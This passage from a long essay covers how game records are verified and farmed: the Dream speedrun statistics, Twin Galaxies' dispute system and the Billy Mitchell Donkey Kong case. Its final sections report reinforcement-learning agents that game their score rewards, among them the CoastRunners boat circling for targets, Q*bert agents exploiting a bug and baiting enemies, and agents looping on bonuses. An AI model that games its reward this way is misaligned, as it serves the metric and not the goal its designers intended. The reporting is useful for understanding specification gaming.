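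Sam could stop counting just after a lucky streak, so the moderators calculated the chance of reaching such an extreme result at any point up to the actual number of attempts. He could also choose the most suspicious set of consecutive streams. With *n* streams there are n(n + 1)/2 such sets, and if each has probability *p* of looking this lucky, the chance that at least one does is no more than

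1 − (1 − p)^(n(n + 1)/2)

They applied a similar correction for choosing Dream out of all Minecraft speedrunners, and another for choosing pearls and rods out of all the random events in the game. Suppose there were ten streams and a thousand runners. Ten streams contain 55 sets of consecutive streams, so the corrections for choosing the streams and the runner would multiply the probability for the pearls alone by 55 and then by 1,000, raising it from 1 in 177 billion to about 1 in 3.2 million.

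The moderators' final estimate of the combined probability was 1 in 7.5 trillion. Without corrections, the chance of both lucky streaks would be about 1 in 2 × 10²², so the corrections raised the estimate by a factor of nearly three billion. PC Gamer's *A brief summary of the cheating scandal surrounding YouTube's biggest Minecraft speedrunner* describes a figure of 1 in 177 billion as accounting for sampling bias, but that figure matches the uncorrected calculation for pearls.

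The moderators also looked for a fault in Minecraft's random number generation. The game uses one generator for trades and many other purposes, but creates a new one for each blaze that dies. A single fault was therefore unlikely to affect both, and it would have had to favor Dream in six sessions without affecting other runners.

Dream denied cheating. He complained that the moderators had left out his earlier streams. They answered that ordinary luck on other days wouldn't make six extraordinary days any likelier, and that they had already corrected for the choice of streams. He then published a 19-page reply, supposedly by an astrophysicist with expertise in statistics, which concluded that he had just been lucky. Dexerto's *Dream's report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team* quotes a self-described particle physicist on Reddit who found "absurd errors" in it.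 On 31 December the moderators announced that they had read the reply and would not reinstate his time.

Their estimate of 1 in 7.5 trillion is an upper limit on the chance that such luck would turn up in an honest community, not the chance that Dream was innocent. The chance that he was innocent also depends on how likely cheating was beforehand. But even someone who thought only one top runner in a million would alter the game should find tampering far more likely than such luck.

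The calculation couldn't show who had changed the odds or whether they had done it deliberately. According to Kotaku Australia, Dream wrote in 2021 that the moderators had been "mostly right" and that he felt terrible for having publicly disparaged them. He said he had been running a disallowed modification without realizing it.

The moderators rejected Dream's time of 19 minutes and 24 seconds as illegitimate "beyond any reasonable doubt", according to *DreamWasTaken Investigation Results*. They didn't need to be that certain. Under Speedrun.com's *Moderation Rules*, a community can reject a run that doesn't meet its usual burden of proof, even if nobody has proved cheating. This seems reasonable for a leaderboard, because the player has the evidence and is asking strangers to believe the claim.

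### The cost of checking

Twin Galaxies referees used to watch submitted tapes in full, as volunteers, and charged players nothing. After a change of ownership, the organization began to charge in April 2013. bit-tech's *Twin Galaxies starts charging for score submissions* (2013) lists the fees:

| Length of video | Fee | Submissions included | Cost per hour at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | $25 | 1 | $12.50 |
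| Up to 6 hours | $60 | 3 | $10.00 |
| Up to 12 hours | $75 | 5 | $6.25 |

Even the highest rate would barely have paid someone to watch a game, let alone investigate it. But $25 is a lot to ask of a player submitting a three-minute game, especially if the player isn't sure the referee will accept it. The new owners had suggested $15 the previous November. Twin Galaxies has since given the checking to its community, whose members vote on scores.

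Marathons don't fit the scale. A referee would need more than seven eight-hour days to watch McAllister's 58 hours of Asteroids once. Farming makes this worse because it produces long games in which little changes, and a referee could easily doze off and miss the one moment that matters. A tournament track with limited lives saves referees time and reduces the physical strain on players.

To limit the work, most record-keepers check important scores more closely than others. Under the speedrun.com rules, moderators are expected to watch the top run in a category from start to finish, but a small portion may be enough for an unremarkable run. For highly competitive records, they can ask for more evidence, such as streams that show the player's skill over a longer period. This focuses the checking where a false score would do most harm, but false scores well down the rankings will probably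 go undetected.

Software can take over some of the work by checking a signature in moments and letting a referee play an input replay back at high speed. At twenty-two times normal speed, which giro-X used for Rolling Crash, a 58-hour recording would take a little over two and a half hours to watch. At that speed, a referee could notice a player doing the same thing all day, but not judge how well they did it.

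### Real scores by disputed methods

A score can pass all these checks and still come from farming. In the Rolling Crash case, giro-X could see from the replay where the points came from, but excluding them required rule 2h.

Longridge made the same distinction in the MARP discussion. He accepted that Vollandt's marathon score on Joust was real, but called it a test of "how much coffee you can drink". He proposed tournament settings as the remedy, because better evidence wouldn't have changed his view of the score.

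Poor evidence can hide the distinction, though. As ersatz_cats points out, a player who knew the roof trick in 1982 could have sent Activision a genuine photograph of a Barnstorming time of 32.04. The company could not have known that the player had gone through the same barn more than once. When ersatz_cats submitted the 29.97 and explained the method, speedrun.com verified it and put it in its own category. Twin Galaxies has banned glitches since its early days, so the same flight would have broken its rules.

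## Making, challenging and reversing a ruling

At Twin Galaxies, an appointed referee used to decide whether a score stayed on the board. Members now vote on new scores and can challenge old ones, and administrators make the final decision on challenges. The hardest test of this system was the case of Billy Mitchell, a Donkey Kong champion. Twin Galaxies removed his scores in 2018, and the disputes that followed were still leading to lawsuits in 2026.

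### Referees and voters

Referees watched record attempts in person or, from the 1990s, on videotapes that players sent from home. This practice continued until 2014, when Walter Day sold Twin Galaxies to Jace Hall, who had worked in the video game industry. These dates come from a California Court of Appeal opinion on the Mitchell case, which Twin Galaxies' lawyer attached to Tashroudian (2022), *Declaration of David A. Tashroudian*.

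The referees kept tapes confidential to protect players' strategies, so hardly anyone else could check their decisions. Some referees were also close to the people they judged. Todd Rogers, whose own records Twin Galaxies later threw out, refereed Mitchell's Donkey Kong records of 2007 and 2010. Perfect Pacman's *The evidence against Billy Mitchell* describes Day as Mitchell's longtime business partner. That website is openly hostile to Mitchell, but the two men certainly worked together in the 1980s, when Day took Mitchell on trips to check other players' reported scores.

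The 2007 documentary *The King of Kong* made these ties famous. According to Total Gaming Network's *King of Nothing* (2018), Twin Galaxies refused challenger Steve Wiebe's tape of a million-point Donkey Kong game. Wiebe then set a record live. A few hours later Mitchell submitted a tape with a higher score, and Twin Galaxies accepted it. The organization had a respectable reason to refuse Wiebe's tape, because his machine contained an unofficial circuit board that ran two games. But a player who saw only the two outcomes could easily suspect favoritism, and could not check without the tapes.

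A small hobby can't avoid such conflicts entirely, since the people who know a game well enough to referee it are usually players. Twin Galaxies could still have asked referees not to judge their friends' scores, or published the tapes after a few years, when the strategies were no longer secret.

Public voting makes it much harder for one person to get a friend's score approved, but it makes rulings less consistent. A Twin Galaxies member's page carries a complaint, headed "Another adjudication fiasco", that voters had accepted some submissions and rejected others although all of them were valid. The page seems to belong to redelf, who ranks first on the Joust marathon board. It lists 107,301,150 points on Joust and 41,838,740 on Asteroids, which match John McAllister's totals exactly, so the complaint probably came from one of the most experienced record-holders on the site.

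The post doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the voters were wrong, but the activity list beside it suggests why they might be erratic. It shows that redelf had opened ten polls for levels of one Nintendo Wii game, Geometry Wars: Galaxies. Few voters can know all those levels well, and each poll may attract different people. A referee could at least learn the game once and apply the same standard to all ten.

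### The dispute system

Voting on new submissions did not address the thousands of old scores that Hall had bought with the database. On 30 June 2017, Twin Galaxies (2017) previewed a system for challenging them. Every score would link to a form where a member could publicly claim that the score was invalid and that they had objective evidence. Other members would discuss the claim, add evidence for or against it, and vote. Once the votes for removal had enough weight, the administrators would review everything and decide whether to remove the score.

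To file a claim, a member needed 4,000 credibility points, which people seem to earn mainly by helping to judge submissions. Twin Galaxies set a high bar because an open dispute marks a score as questionable. It expected experienced members to start fewer unjustified disputes, but admitted that it didn't yet know whether they would. But credibility points measure activity on the site, so somebody who can take a game's program apart may have none, and must then persuade a member with enough points to file the claim and take responsibility for it. This worked in the Rogers case, where Koziel analyzed Dragster and Moreland filed the dispute.

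Any verified member could vote, however few points they had. This let in people with useful knowledge, including anyone who had found the evidence but couldn't file the claim. But a vote is an odd way to decide whether a circuit board can produce a certain picture, and the voters may include the player's friends and enemies. Twin Galaxies also described votes only as building up towards removal, and mentioned no number that would clear the player.

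The administrators' review guarded against a popular but mistaken vote. They could also end voting early if the evidence was incontrovertible, for instance when a score from a European console was listed on an American track. However, the administrators worked for the company that owned the database, and they might also have run the investigation. A player who thought the administrators were wrong could not appeal to anyone else at Twin Galaxies.

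If the administrators rejected a recommendation to remove a score, the claim stayed open for more evidence and more votes. It could "never go away", in Twin Galaxies' words. There is a good reason for this, because decisive evidence can turn up decades after a game. The cost falls on honest players, who can never be acquitted. Repeated reviews also give the administrators repeated chances to make the same mistake. If each review had a 2 percent chance of wrongly removing a valid score, ten independent reviews would have a chance of

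1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, since the same people would be looking at much of the same evidence each time. But a rule that a new review requires new evidence would have cost little.

Finally, members earned and lost no points for taking part in disputes. Twin Galaxies wanted them to act out of concern for the database, not to benefit their own accounts. This sensibly removes a reason to file or support claims for gain. It also means that weeks of technical work go unrewarded, so the people who do it are likely to feel strongly about the result, either because they love accurate records or because they dislike the player. Twin Galaxies somewhat undermined the principle by adding that member profiles would probably show how many successful claims each person had made, which would give members a personal reason to file them.

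### Rulings that another judge could reproduce

TASVideos relies on appointed judges, as the old Twin Galaxies did, but its guidance compares judging to a trial whose outcome "should be reproducible regardless of participants". A reviewer may first check that the submitted input file plays back correctly and look for obvious improvements. A judge then claims the submission, so that two people don't do the same work, watches the run, asks for feedback and publishes a note explaining the decision. Later judges can use the note to check whether similar runs got similar treatment.

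Rulings are easier to check at TASVideos than at Twin Galaxies. TASVideos' one unbreakable rule is that an input file must play back from beginning to end for several users, so anybody who doubts a judge can run the evidence again. A witness's memory of a 2007 convention can't be tested this way. When a case reveals a flaw in a rule, the site expects judges to consider how to change the rule instead of enforcing it blindly. This makes rulings somewhat less reproducible, because two judges may spot different flaws, but publishing the changed rule restores reproducibility for the next case.

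TASVideos generally leaves published movies in place when its rules change. The administrator feos regarded having to unpublish a run as a sign of bad rules. Twin Galaxies likewise kept the Joust 2 scores of teams who had played before the rule about a dead partner existed.

New evidence about an old game is a different matter. If a rule required original hardware in 2007 and somebody shows in 2018 that a player used something else, removing the score enforces a rule the player knew about. MARP did much the same when it zeroed the Rolling Crash score under an existing general rule. The main difficulty in such cases is proof, because evidence may have been lost over the years.

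### The case against Mitchell's tapes

In Donkey Kong, a Nintendo game of 1981, the player climbs a building site while an ape throws barrels. Mitchell was 17 when he set a record of 874,300 points in 1982. In 1999 he claimed the first perfect score on Pac-Man. The dispute concerned three later Donkey Kong scores, each above a million:

| Score | Usual name | Date | Basis for the record | Twin Galaxies' finding in 2018 |
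|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,047,200 | King of Kong | 28 December 2004 in the court's account, 4 June 2005 in Guinness's | Tape | Tape not from original hardware |
| 1,050,200 | Mortgage Brokers, after the convention where Mitchell played | 14 July 2007 | Referees and tape | Tape not from original hardware |
| 1,062,800 | Boomers, after an arcade in Florida | 31 July 2010 | Referees and tape, of which only partial footage survives | No decision |

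All three were on the track for original arcade machines, where Twin Galaxies forbids emulators. MAME scores have their own track and rules of evidence, because MAME lets a player save a position and return to it after a mistake. A player could stitch together a perfect-looking game this way, record the playback on videotape and present it as an arcade game. An input recording and a special build of MAME would make that harder, but a videotape alone would not. The accusation was therefore fraud, and nobody was objecting to how Mitchell collected his points.

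Jeremy Young, a moderator of the Donkey Kong Forum, made the claim. *Billy Mitchell has Donkey Kong record stripped* (NE_Brian, 2018) reproduces Twin Galaxies' ruling, which dates the claim to 2 February 2018. Total Gaming Network's copy of the ruling gives 28 August 2017. Both dates have a basis, since Young questioned a video of the Boomers score in August and published his main evidence from the tapes in February.

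That evidence came from the fraction of a second in which the game draws a new level. An arcade machine sends its picture to the screen in a sweep from left to right while the program is still drawing, so different parts of one frame show slightly different moments. MAME captures the whole picture at once. On the level with the barrels, the program draws the girders one after another. The arcade machine's frame shows pieces of five girders, while MAME's shows two complete girders and half of the third.

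Mitchell's tapes showed three girders. Under some of MAME's timing settings, the third has a short line sticking out of it, which investigators called the girder finger. The finger became the best-known detail of the case, but Perfect Pacman stresses that other causes can produce one and that the important evidence is the three-girder picture around it. The tapes also lack a frame that an arcade machine briefly draws when a player finishes the level with the rivets, in which the falling girders form a crude ramp.

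This is better evidence than arguing about whether Mitchell was good enough to score a million, because it follows from how the two systems draw a picture. The evidence is also stronger because he presented the tapes as direct feeds, meaning recordings of the machine's own video signal. If the screen had been filmed with a camera, the shutter could have caused some of the same effects. Another player, Wes Copeland, offered $1,000 to anyone who could produce the girder finger screen on original hardware, and nobody did.

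Other oddities support the claim less strongly. On the 1,050,200 tape, the title flashes red only 15 times before the game starts, compared with 24 on an arcade machine, as though somebody had paused a playback. The tape also ends with an extra credit, despite no obvious reason to insert a coin during a record attempt. The first two tapes show the picture sideways in the direction that old versions of MAME used, which is the opposite of an arcade machine's. A technician working for Mitchell suggested that reversed cables or a monitor mounted upside down might explain this. The tapes also lack sound and footage of the machine starting up, either of which would probably have revealed an emulator. But plenty of honest people fail to record the sound, and even Perfect Pacman concedes that these gaps prove nothing.

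### The April 2018 ruling

Twin Galaxies ruled on 12 April 2018, ten weeks after Young published the tape evidence. It had copies of both complete tapes from more than one source, and had tested real Donkey Kong boards without seeing the three-girder picture. It found that the two tapes "were not produced by the direct feed output" of an original, unmodified board. It added that Carlos Pineiro, who had examined the question on Mitchell's behalf, had reached a conclusion consistent with its own. The two sides later disagreed about whether Pineiro had been working for Mitchell.

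In its ruling, Twin Galaxies said it didn't have enough direct evidence to decide about the Boomers score. It also declined to say that the tapes came from MAME, because it would first have had to rule out every other emulator and any visual effects software. It didn't need to identify the source, since the track allowed only original hardware. This restraint was sensible, but Michigan Public (2018) went further than the ruling, reporting that Twin Galaxies had found Mitchell using "improperly modified software".

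The penalty was much broader than the findings. Twin Galaxies removed all of Mitchell's scores, including the Boomers score, which it hadn't ruled on, and undisputed scores on other games. It also banned him from its leaderboards and named Wiebe as the first official million-point player, but insisted that it was judging only the scores and "not evaluating people".

That statement is hard to reconcile with the ban. There is a case for removing a player's other scores, because somebody who submits one false tape may well have submitted more, and Twin Galaxies had removed Rogers's other scores three months earlier. But that argument requires finding that the player was dishonest. Twin Galaxies had concluded only that two tapes came from the wrong kind of machine, and it didn't explain why that justified a ban.

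### Mitchell's answer

Mitchell has always said that he played on genuine machines. In his sworn *Declaration of William Mitchell* (2020), he accuses Twin Galaxies of defaming him by stating as fact that he did not. His evidence was mostly about the occasions when he played.

Mitchell said that for the Mortgage Brokers score, a senior Nintendo engineer checked the circuit board and sent it to the convention's organizers, who put it in the machine and locked the machine in a hotel room. He said that two Twin Galaxies referees watched the game, that the engineer checked the board again afterwards, and that he had no access to the board before or after the game. Day, the referees, the organizers and other witnesses supported him in sworn statements. For the Boomers score, he had statements from the referees, the arcade's manager and the company that supplied the machine. Robert Childs, who owned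 the showroom where Mitchell said he played the King of Kong game, swore that its machines contained only original hardware.

Mitchell also disputed the tapes' authenticity. In an interview soon after Young's claim, he accepted that the footage Young had analyzed showed MAME, but denied that it came from his original tape. He pointed out that neither his face nor his voice was on the tapes. A man who had kept copies for ten years before they reached Hall had written emails about a "master plan" to "take [Mitchell] down". Mitchell submitted evidence that no version of MAME could produce the girder finger before 2007, well after the King of Kong game.

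Twin Galaxies called the evidence about MAME versions unreliable. The people who had supplied the tapes swore that they hadn't altered them. Twin Galaxies also noted that anyone could compare the King of Kong tape with the footage in the film. That makes it unlikely that somebody had swapped in a different game, but it doesn't rule out changes to individual frames. A forger making those changes would have had to alter dozens of very briefly visible frames to match emulator behavior that nobody was yet looking for.

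His strongest complaint was about the investigation. Day and Mitchell both said they had urged Hall to interview the witnesses, and that Hall refused and said he didn't care what anybody said. Day said that in a call in March 2018, a month before the ruling, Hall asked him, "How will you feel when I announce that Billy cheated?" Twin Galaxies did text one referee to ask about "shenanigans" around Mitchell's scores. The referee replied that anything was possible, but later swore that the scores were accurate.

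Hall answered that nobody had posted evidence of live performances on the site before the ruling, that Mitchell had never asked him to interview anyone in particular, and that witnesses were irrelevant to what a circuit board can draw. He was right about the tapes, because somebody who watched Mitchell play at a convention can't say whether the tape in the archive shows that game. But Twin Galaxies also removed the scores. If Mitchell really had scored 1,050,200 points on a verified board in front of two referees, the score would have been real even if the tape was false. To justify the whole penalty, Hall should have spent the few days it would have taken to talk to the witnesses, even if he expected to learn nothing.

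### Guinness, the lawsuit and the settlement

Guinness had relied on Twin Galaxies for Mitchell's records, so it disqualified them, including his perfect Pac-Man score, in April 2018. Guinness World Records (2020) announced that its records team had unanimously reversed the decision because of "compelling new evidence". It restored the Pac-Man record and four Donkey Kong scores, effective 10 June 2020, while Twin Galaxies' ban on the same scores remained in place.

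Twin Galaxies (2020) responded by posting its court documents in the dispute thread, along with a letter from Mitchell's side describing the evidence that had persuaded other record-keepers. It said it would always consider new evidence, even after a definitive ruling, and that nobody needed a lawyer to submit it. Then it closed the thread again to avoid clutter.

Mitchell sued for defamation in Los Angeles in April 2019, and Twin Galaxies tried to end the case early under a California law against weak lawsuits that punish people for speaking in public. The trial judge refused in October 2020, though he ordered Mitchell, who lived in another state, to post a bond of $81,225. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in October 2021.

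The court hadn't considered who was right, although supporters sometimes treat its decision as clearing Mitchell. At this stage, California judges accept the plaintiff's evidence as true and ask only whether the claim has "minimal merit". The opinion that Tashroudian attached is useful to record-keepers because the judges explained why they read Twin Galaxies' ruling as an accusation of cheating. They reasoned that Twin Galaxies wouldn't have removed all of Mitchell's scores if it had meant only that two tapes were faulty. A narrow finding therefore gives an organization much less protection if the penalty implies a broader one. The judges also thought a jury could find that Hall deliberately avoided the truth by refusing to hear witnesses.

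The technical case became more detailed in September 2022, when the hardware engineer Tanner Fokkens published an analysis of the game's program and MAME's source code that explained why each system draws its screens as it does. Perfect Pacman's *New technical analysis* (2022) presents the analysis as independent, but Fokkens was a moderator of the Donkey Kong Forum, as Young was, and had been researching the case since before 2018. His involvement matters less than the fact that other people can check his reasoning against the code.

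Mitchell and Twin Galaxies settled in January 2024, before trial. Mitchell's side had obtained an opinion from Michael Zyda, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. According to Twin Galaxies' statement, in GoNintendo's *Billy Mitchell's Donkey Kong records officially reinstated by Twin Galaxies*, Zyda concluded that the tapes could show an original board that was "malfunctioning likely due to degradation of components".

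If so, the scores might have met the letter of the hardware rule, because a worn-out board is still original and unmodified. But the three tapes supposedly came from different machines over several years, so the same rare fault would have had to recur and make an arcade board draw like an emulator each time. The explanation also fits awkwardly with Mitchell's earlier evidence that a Nintendo engineer had checked the 2007 board before and after the game. If somebody could age a real board until it drew three girders, much of Young's case would fail. The parties settled, so no trial tested Zyda's opinion against Fokkens's analysis.

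Under the settlement, Twin Galaxies restored all of Mitchell's scores to what it called its official historical database. GameSpot's *Twin Galaxies Has Reinstated Billy Mitchell's Donkey Kong Records, Kind Of* explains that this is a sealed copy of the rankings as they stood in 2014. The ban remained, and the scores did not return to the live leaderboard, where 1,062,800 would have put Mitchell in 17th place. Tashroudian called the settlement a "business decision".

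Twin Galaxies also archived Young's dispute thread and removed it from public view, according to PC Gamer's *After a 6-year brawl, Billy Mitchell is back in the record books*. In 2017, Twin Galaxies had promised to keep removed scores and their discussions available for reference, with no information lost. The archive may have preserved everything, but readers could no longer see the original discussion behind the system's best-known ruling and had to rely on copies and on websites that had taken a side.

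The pictures on the tapes are still strong evidence that the recordings didn't come from a normally working arcade machine. They don't show how the games were played, and Perfect Pacman's suspicion that somebody assembled them from saved positions is unproven. The witnesses support Mitchell's account of 2007 and 2010, but they can't explain the pictures on the tapes.

### The cases that followed

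Later judgments have been about what people said during the dispute. Karl Jobst, an Australian YouTuber with more than a million followers, had made many videos about Mitchell, including one about Mitchell's lawsuit against another YouTuber, Benjamin Smith, who had since died by suicide. In Barlow (2025), *Mitchell v Jobst*, a Queensland judge ruled on 1 April 2025 that Jobst had defamed Mitchell. He awarded Mitchell 350,000 Australian dollars in damages, including 50,000 for aggravating conduct, plus about 40,000 in interest.

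All five defamatory meanings that Mitchell alleged concerned Smith. They included claims that Mitchell had received a large payment and had played a part in Smith's death. Jobst tried to argue in his defense that Mitchell's reputation as a cheat left little to damage, but the court did not rule on whether the girders came from MAME. A reader of AAP's *Arcade champion wins lawsuit against YouTube creator*, which opens with the champion "savouring another victory", could easily miss that.

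Jobst went bankrupt and then sued Mitchell in a Florida federal court in April 2026. Kotaku's *YouTuber Who Lost Lawsuit To Donkey Kong High Score Contender Billy Mitchell* reports that he represented himself. Jobst (2026) complains that Mitchell accused him online of "serious illegal activity" around the bankruptcy, although the trustees had told creditors they had found no offense. Mitchell asked the court in June to throw the case out (*Defendant William James Mitchell's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, 2026). In these filings, neither man asks the court to decide anything about Donkey Kong.

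### Farming the rankings themselves

Record-keepers also publish summaries, such as how many world records each player holds, and these can be farmed too. A score is already a proxy for skill at one game, and a total of first places combines many such proxies into one for skill at games in general. The total doesn't show how many people competed on each track, how hard the game was or how close the runner-up came. A player can therefore raise it by finding empty tracks instead of getting better at any game.

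The list of scores on redelf's page, which has well over a hundred first places, shows how little such a total may convey. One is the 58-hour game of Asteroids. Four others are scores of exactly 99 on variations of Street Racer, an Atari home console game whose counter probably stops at 99. A simple count gives each of them the same weight. Nothing suggests that the player chose these tracks to inflate a total, and somebody who loves old games might easily play all of them, but a player who did want to inflate a total could do it the same way.

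In an undated announcement, Twin Galaxies stopped counting a first place towards a member's total of world records if the track has only one entry. Those first places now go into a separate tally called "Other TG Records". The organization also planned an "Achievement Only" setting for tracks where only one score is possible or where reaching a set score completes the task. It said it valued both achievement and competition and wanted to distinguish between them. It did not accuse anyone of farming.

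The change makes it only slightly harder to inflate a total. Two friends who each submit a score on the same ten empty tracks, and take turns winning, can get five world records each, using two submissions per record instead of one. The rule also has an odd effect on honest players. Someone who is alone on a track gains a world record when a rival competes and loses, so a rival can deny them the record by staying away.

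Thinly contested tracks also remain the best targets. If a newcomer is exactly as good as everyone already on a track with *n* entries, their chance of taking first place is

1/(n + 1)

That is one in two on a track with one entry, and one in eighteen on the Joust marathon board, which has 17. A player who cares only about the total should still avoid Joust, although beating 17 people is much stronger evidence of skill than beating one. Twin Galaxies could weight each record by the number of entries, but then players would have a reason to recruit friends to submit bad scores.

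Pinball has a more elaborate version of the same problem. The International Flipper Pinball Association (IFPA) ranks players worldwide by the points they earn at events, and it adjusts each event's value with a Tournament Grading Percentage that depends on the format. Longer contests are worth more, which is sound because they separate good players from lucky ones better than short contests do. In most formats, each "meaningful" game adds 4 percent. A 16-player knockout counts as 4 games, or 16 percent, if one game decides each match, but as 22 games, or 88 percent, if each match is the best of seven.

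An organizer can therefore make an event more valuable by changing its format, without attracting better players. Many of the IFPA's conditions look designed to stop organizers from inflating an event's value this way, although its guide reports no cases of it. If players choose from nine games but only five count towards their standing, the event gets credit for five. A qualifying round adds nothing unless it eliminates at least half the field. Groups of four normally count double, but the IFPA has withdrawn this bonus from events where groups play several machines in parallel. The IFPA also stresses that the abbreviation TGP doesn't stand for "Total Games Played".

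Each condition makes the percentage a better measure of how much a contest reveals about its players, but some also give organizers a new target to aim for. In one common format, players may try to qualify as often as they like, and each hour of open qualifying adds 1 percent, up to 20 percent. After 20 hours, each counted game is also worth 16 percent instead of 4. An event with five counted games and 19 hours of qualifying gets 20 + 19 = 39 percent. With one more hour, it gets 80 + 20 = 100 percent. Organizers therefore have a strong incentive to stay open for the twentieth hour, even though it probably reveals no more about the players than the nineteenth.

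## Learning agents that farm arcade scores

Twin Galaxies can ask players to respect the spirit of a game because players have some idea what that means. AI researchers also use arcade games to measure skill, but their players are agents, programs that learn to choose actions. An agent trained on a score has no other guide to what it should do. Some agents have farmed points in ways an arcade referee would recognize, and their makers then had to decide how long a game should last, how to count one that never ends, and which scores to compare.

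### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. On an Atari game, the reward is usually the change in the score. The agent receives the picture on the screen and the reward, and responds with joystick movements. Training makes it more likely to choose actions that increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step *t*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

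Nothing in this sum represents finishing a level or playing as the designer intended. An agent tends to learn to do these things if they raise the score, and to go in circles if that raises it faster. By contrast, a person expects to climb a ladder and avoid a skull before either has affected the score, as Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*

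Discounting also favors quick points. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which set out a common procedure for Atari tests, used a discount factor of 0.99. At twelve decisions a second, a reward six seconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and one a minute away less than a thousandth as much. An agent trained this way gains little by giving up a steady supply of small points for a big bonus at the end of a long level.

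Many researchers also clip each reward to between −1 and 1, so that the same training settings work on different games. The agent then maximizes a proxy for the game's score, which is itself a proxy for skill. In Bowling, for example, clipping makes a large reward for a run of strikes worth no more than the reward for a single pin. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one by one.

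### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known case of an agent farming points comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that most people would see the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for moving along the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

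The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'. OpenAI doesn't mention how many people played, so this figure is only a rough guide. It also reports that the agent scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally. If so, more training would not have fixed the problem, because circling was the better way to score.

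DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, a payment along the way that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Such payments can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, without discounting, each position has a value Φ, and a move earns

Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

A boat that returns to its starting point has then earned a total of zero, whatever route it took. But the CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap. DeepMind's description suggests that the trainers added this reward, while OpenAI describes it as the game's own score. Human players presumably raced anyway because they could see that the game was a race.

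OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human games, asking people to rate its play, or training it on many similar games so that it might learn that the goal of a race is to finish. People who rate an agent's play do a referee's job, but during training instead of afterwards. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of feedback from raters might have prevented the circling. It also warned that an agent could learn the wrong lesson from the other games.

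### Two ways to farm Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their color while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that compares the scores of whole games instead of learning from the reward for each action. In each round, their program made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers and ran each copy on the game. It then combined the alterations of the 50 best copies, weighting the highest scorers most, and started the next round from the result.

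One agent completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the agent gained close to a million points before reaching the researchers' limit of 25,000 steps. If a step is one decision, which covers four frames, the limit is just under 28 minutes of play. The researchers did not know what caused the bug.

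The agent couldn't trigger it reliably. In 30 test games with slightly different starting conditions, it scored low in 22, and the other eight accounted for nearly all of its average of 263,242. Two more training runs with the same method produced agents that averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The best average was therefore a very poor guide to what to expect from the method, or even from the agent's next game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues called the high scores unprecedented, but by July 2019 Twin Galaxies listed a human score of 2,400,000.

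Another agent abandoned the level after gathering a few points and began to bait an enemy. It waited until the enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another life, so the agent kept repeating the move. Shooting-game players would call this an infinite recovery pattern.

On Alien, the researchers saw the agent farm points in a more ordinary way. It picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where new enemies appear to collect points for killing them, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility ended.

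### Time limits, loops and endless games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard set of Atari tests, capped each game at five minutes, or 18,000 frames. The 2017 procedure kept this limit, but many researchers allowed 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues objected that scores under the two limits aren't comparable. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score after 30 minutes is about six times its score after five.

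The caps also produced near-ties on Atlantis and Video Pinball, where several leading agents had all survived to the limit, much as several arcade players can reach the same counterstop. One published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, looked impossible to reach in 30 minutes, so the researchers had probably used a different limit without realizing it.

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed removing the cap, which in practice meant raising it to 100 hours, and ending a game early only if the agent went five minutes without any reward. They needed the second rule because of bugs in the emulator. In Battle Zone, a game could get stuck for more than 20 hours without giving any points. But the rule has the same weakness as Twin Galaxies' 1983 requirement that marathon players keep scoring. It stops an idle agent but not one that is farming, because a farming agent keeps scoring.

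They found several agents like that. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same one until time ran out. They saw very similar behavior in Kangaroo, Krull, Tutankham and Elevator Action. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, the Bank Heist agent farmed badly. It stuck with a low-scoring loop it had found early and didn't explore enough to find anything better, whereas a human leecher would have looked for the best spot.

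In *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Fan (2021) preferred a 30-minute cap on play because agents can circle forever in games like Kangaroo. The cap limits how many points an agent can earn by looping, but it makes comparisons with human records that took several hours unfair to agents.

Better agents caused a different problem. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, Rainbow-IQN, was still gaining points after 100 hours on Atlantis, Defender and the home version of Asteroids. On Asteroids it could play indefinitely in all five training runs, while an earlier agent, Rainbow, never could. Rainbow-IQN had evidently passed the break-even point for extra lives, though the researchers don't mention whether it lurked. The hours after that point at least test a human player's endurance, but they don't test a program's, because a program doesn't get tired.

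When they averaged the results, the researchers counted an endless game as 200 percent of the human world record. This is an arbitrary number, like the 10,000,000-point targets in Japan, but they needed some finite value. It also has a large effect on the average:

| Time limit | Rainbow-IQN's median, as a share of world records | Its mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
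| 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| None | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Three endless games out of 58, each counted as 200 percent, contribute 10.3 percentage points to the final mean, or a third of it. They hardly change the median, which Toromanoff and colleagues rightly considered the more relevant figure.

### World records as the baseline

These percentages look low because of what the researchers chose to compare the agent with. They calculated

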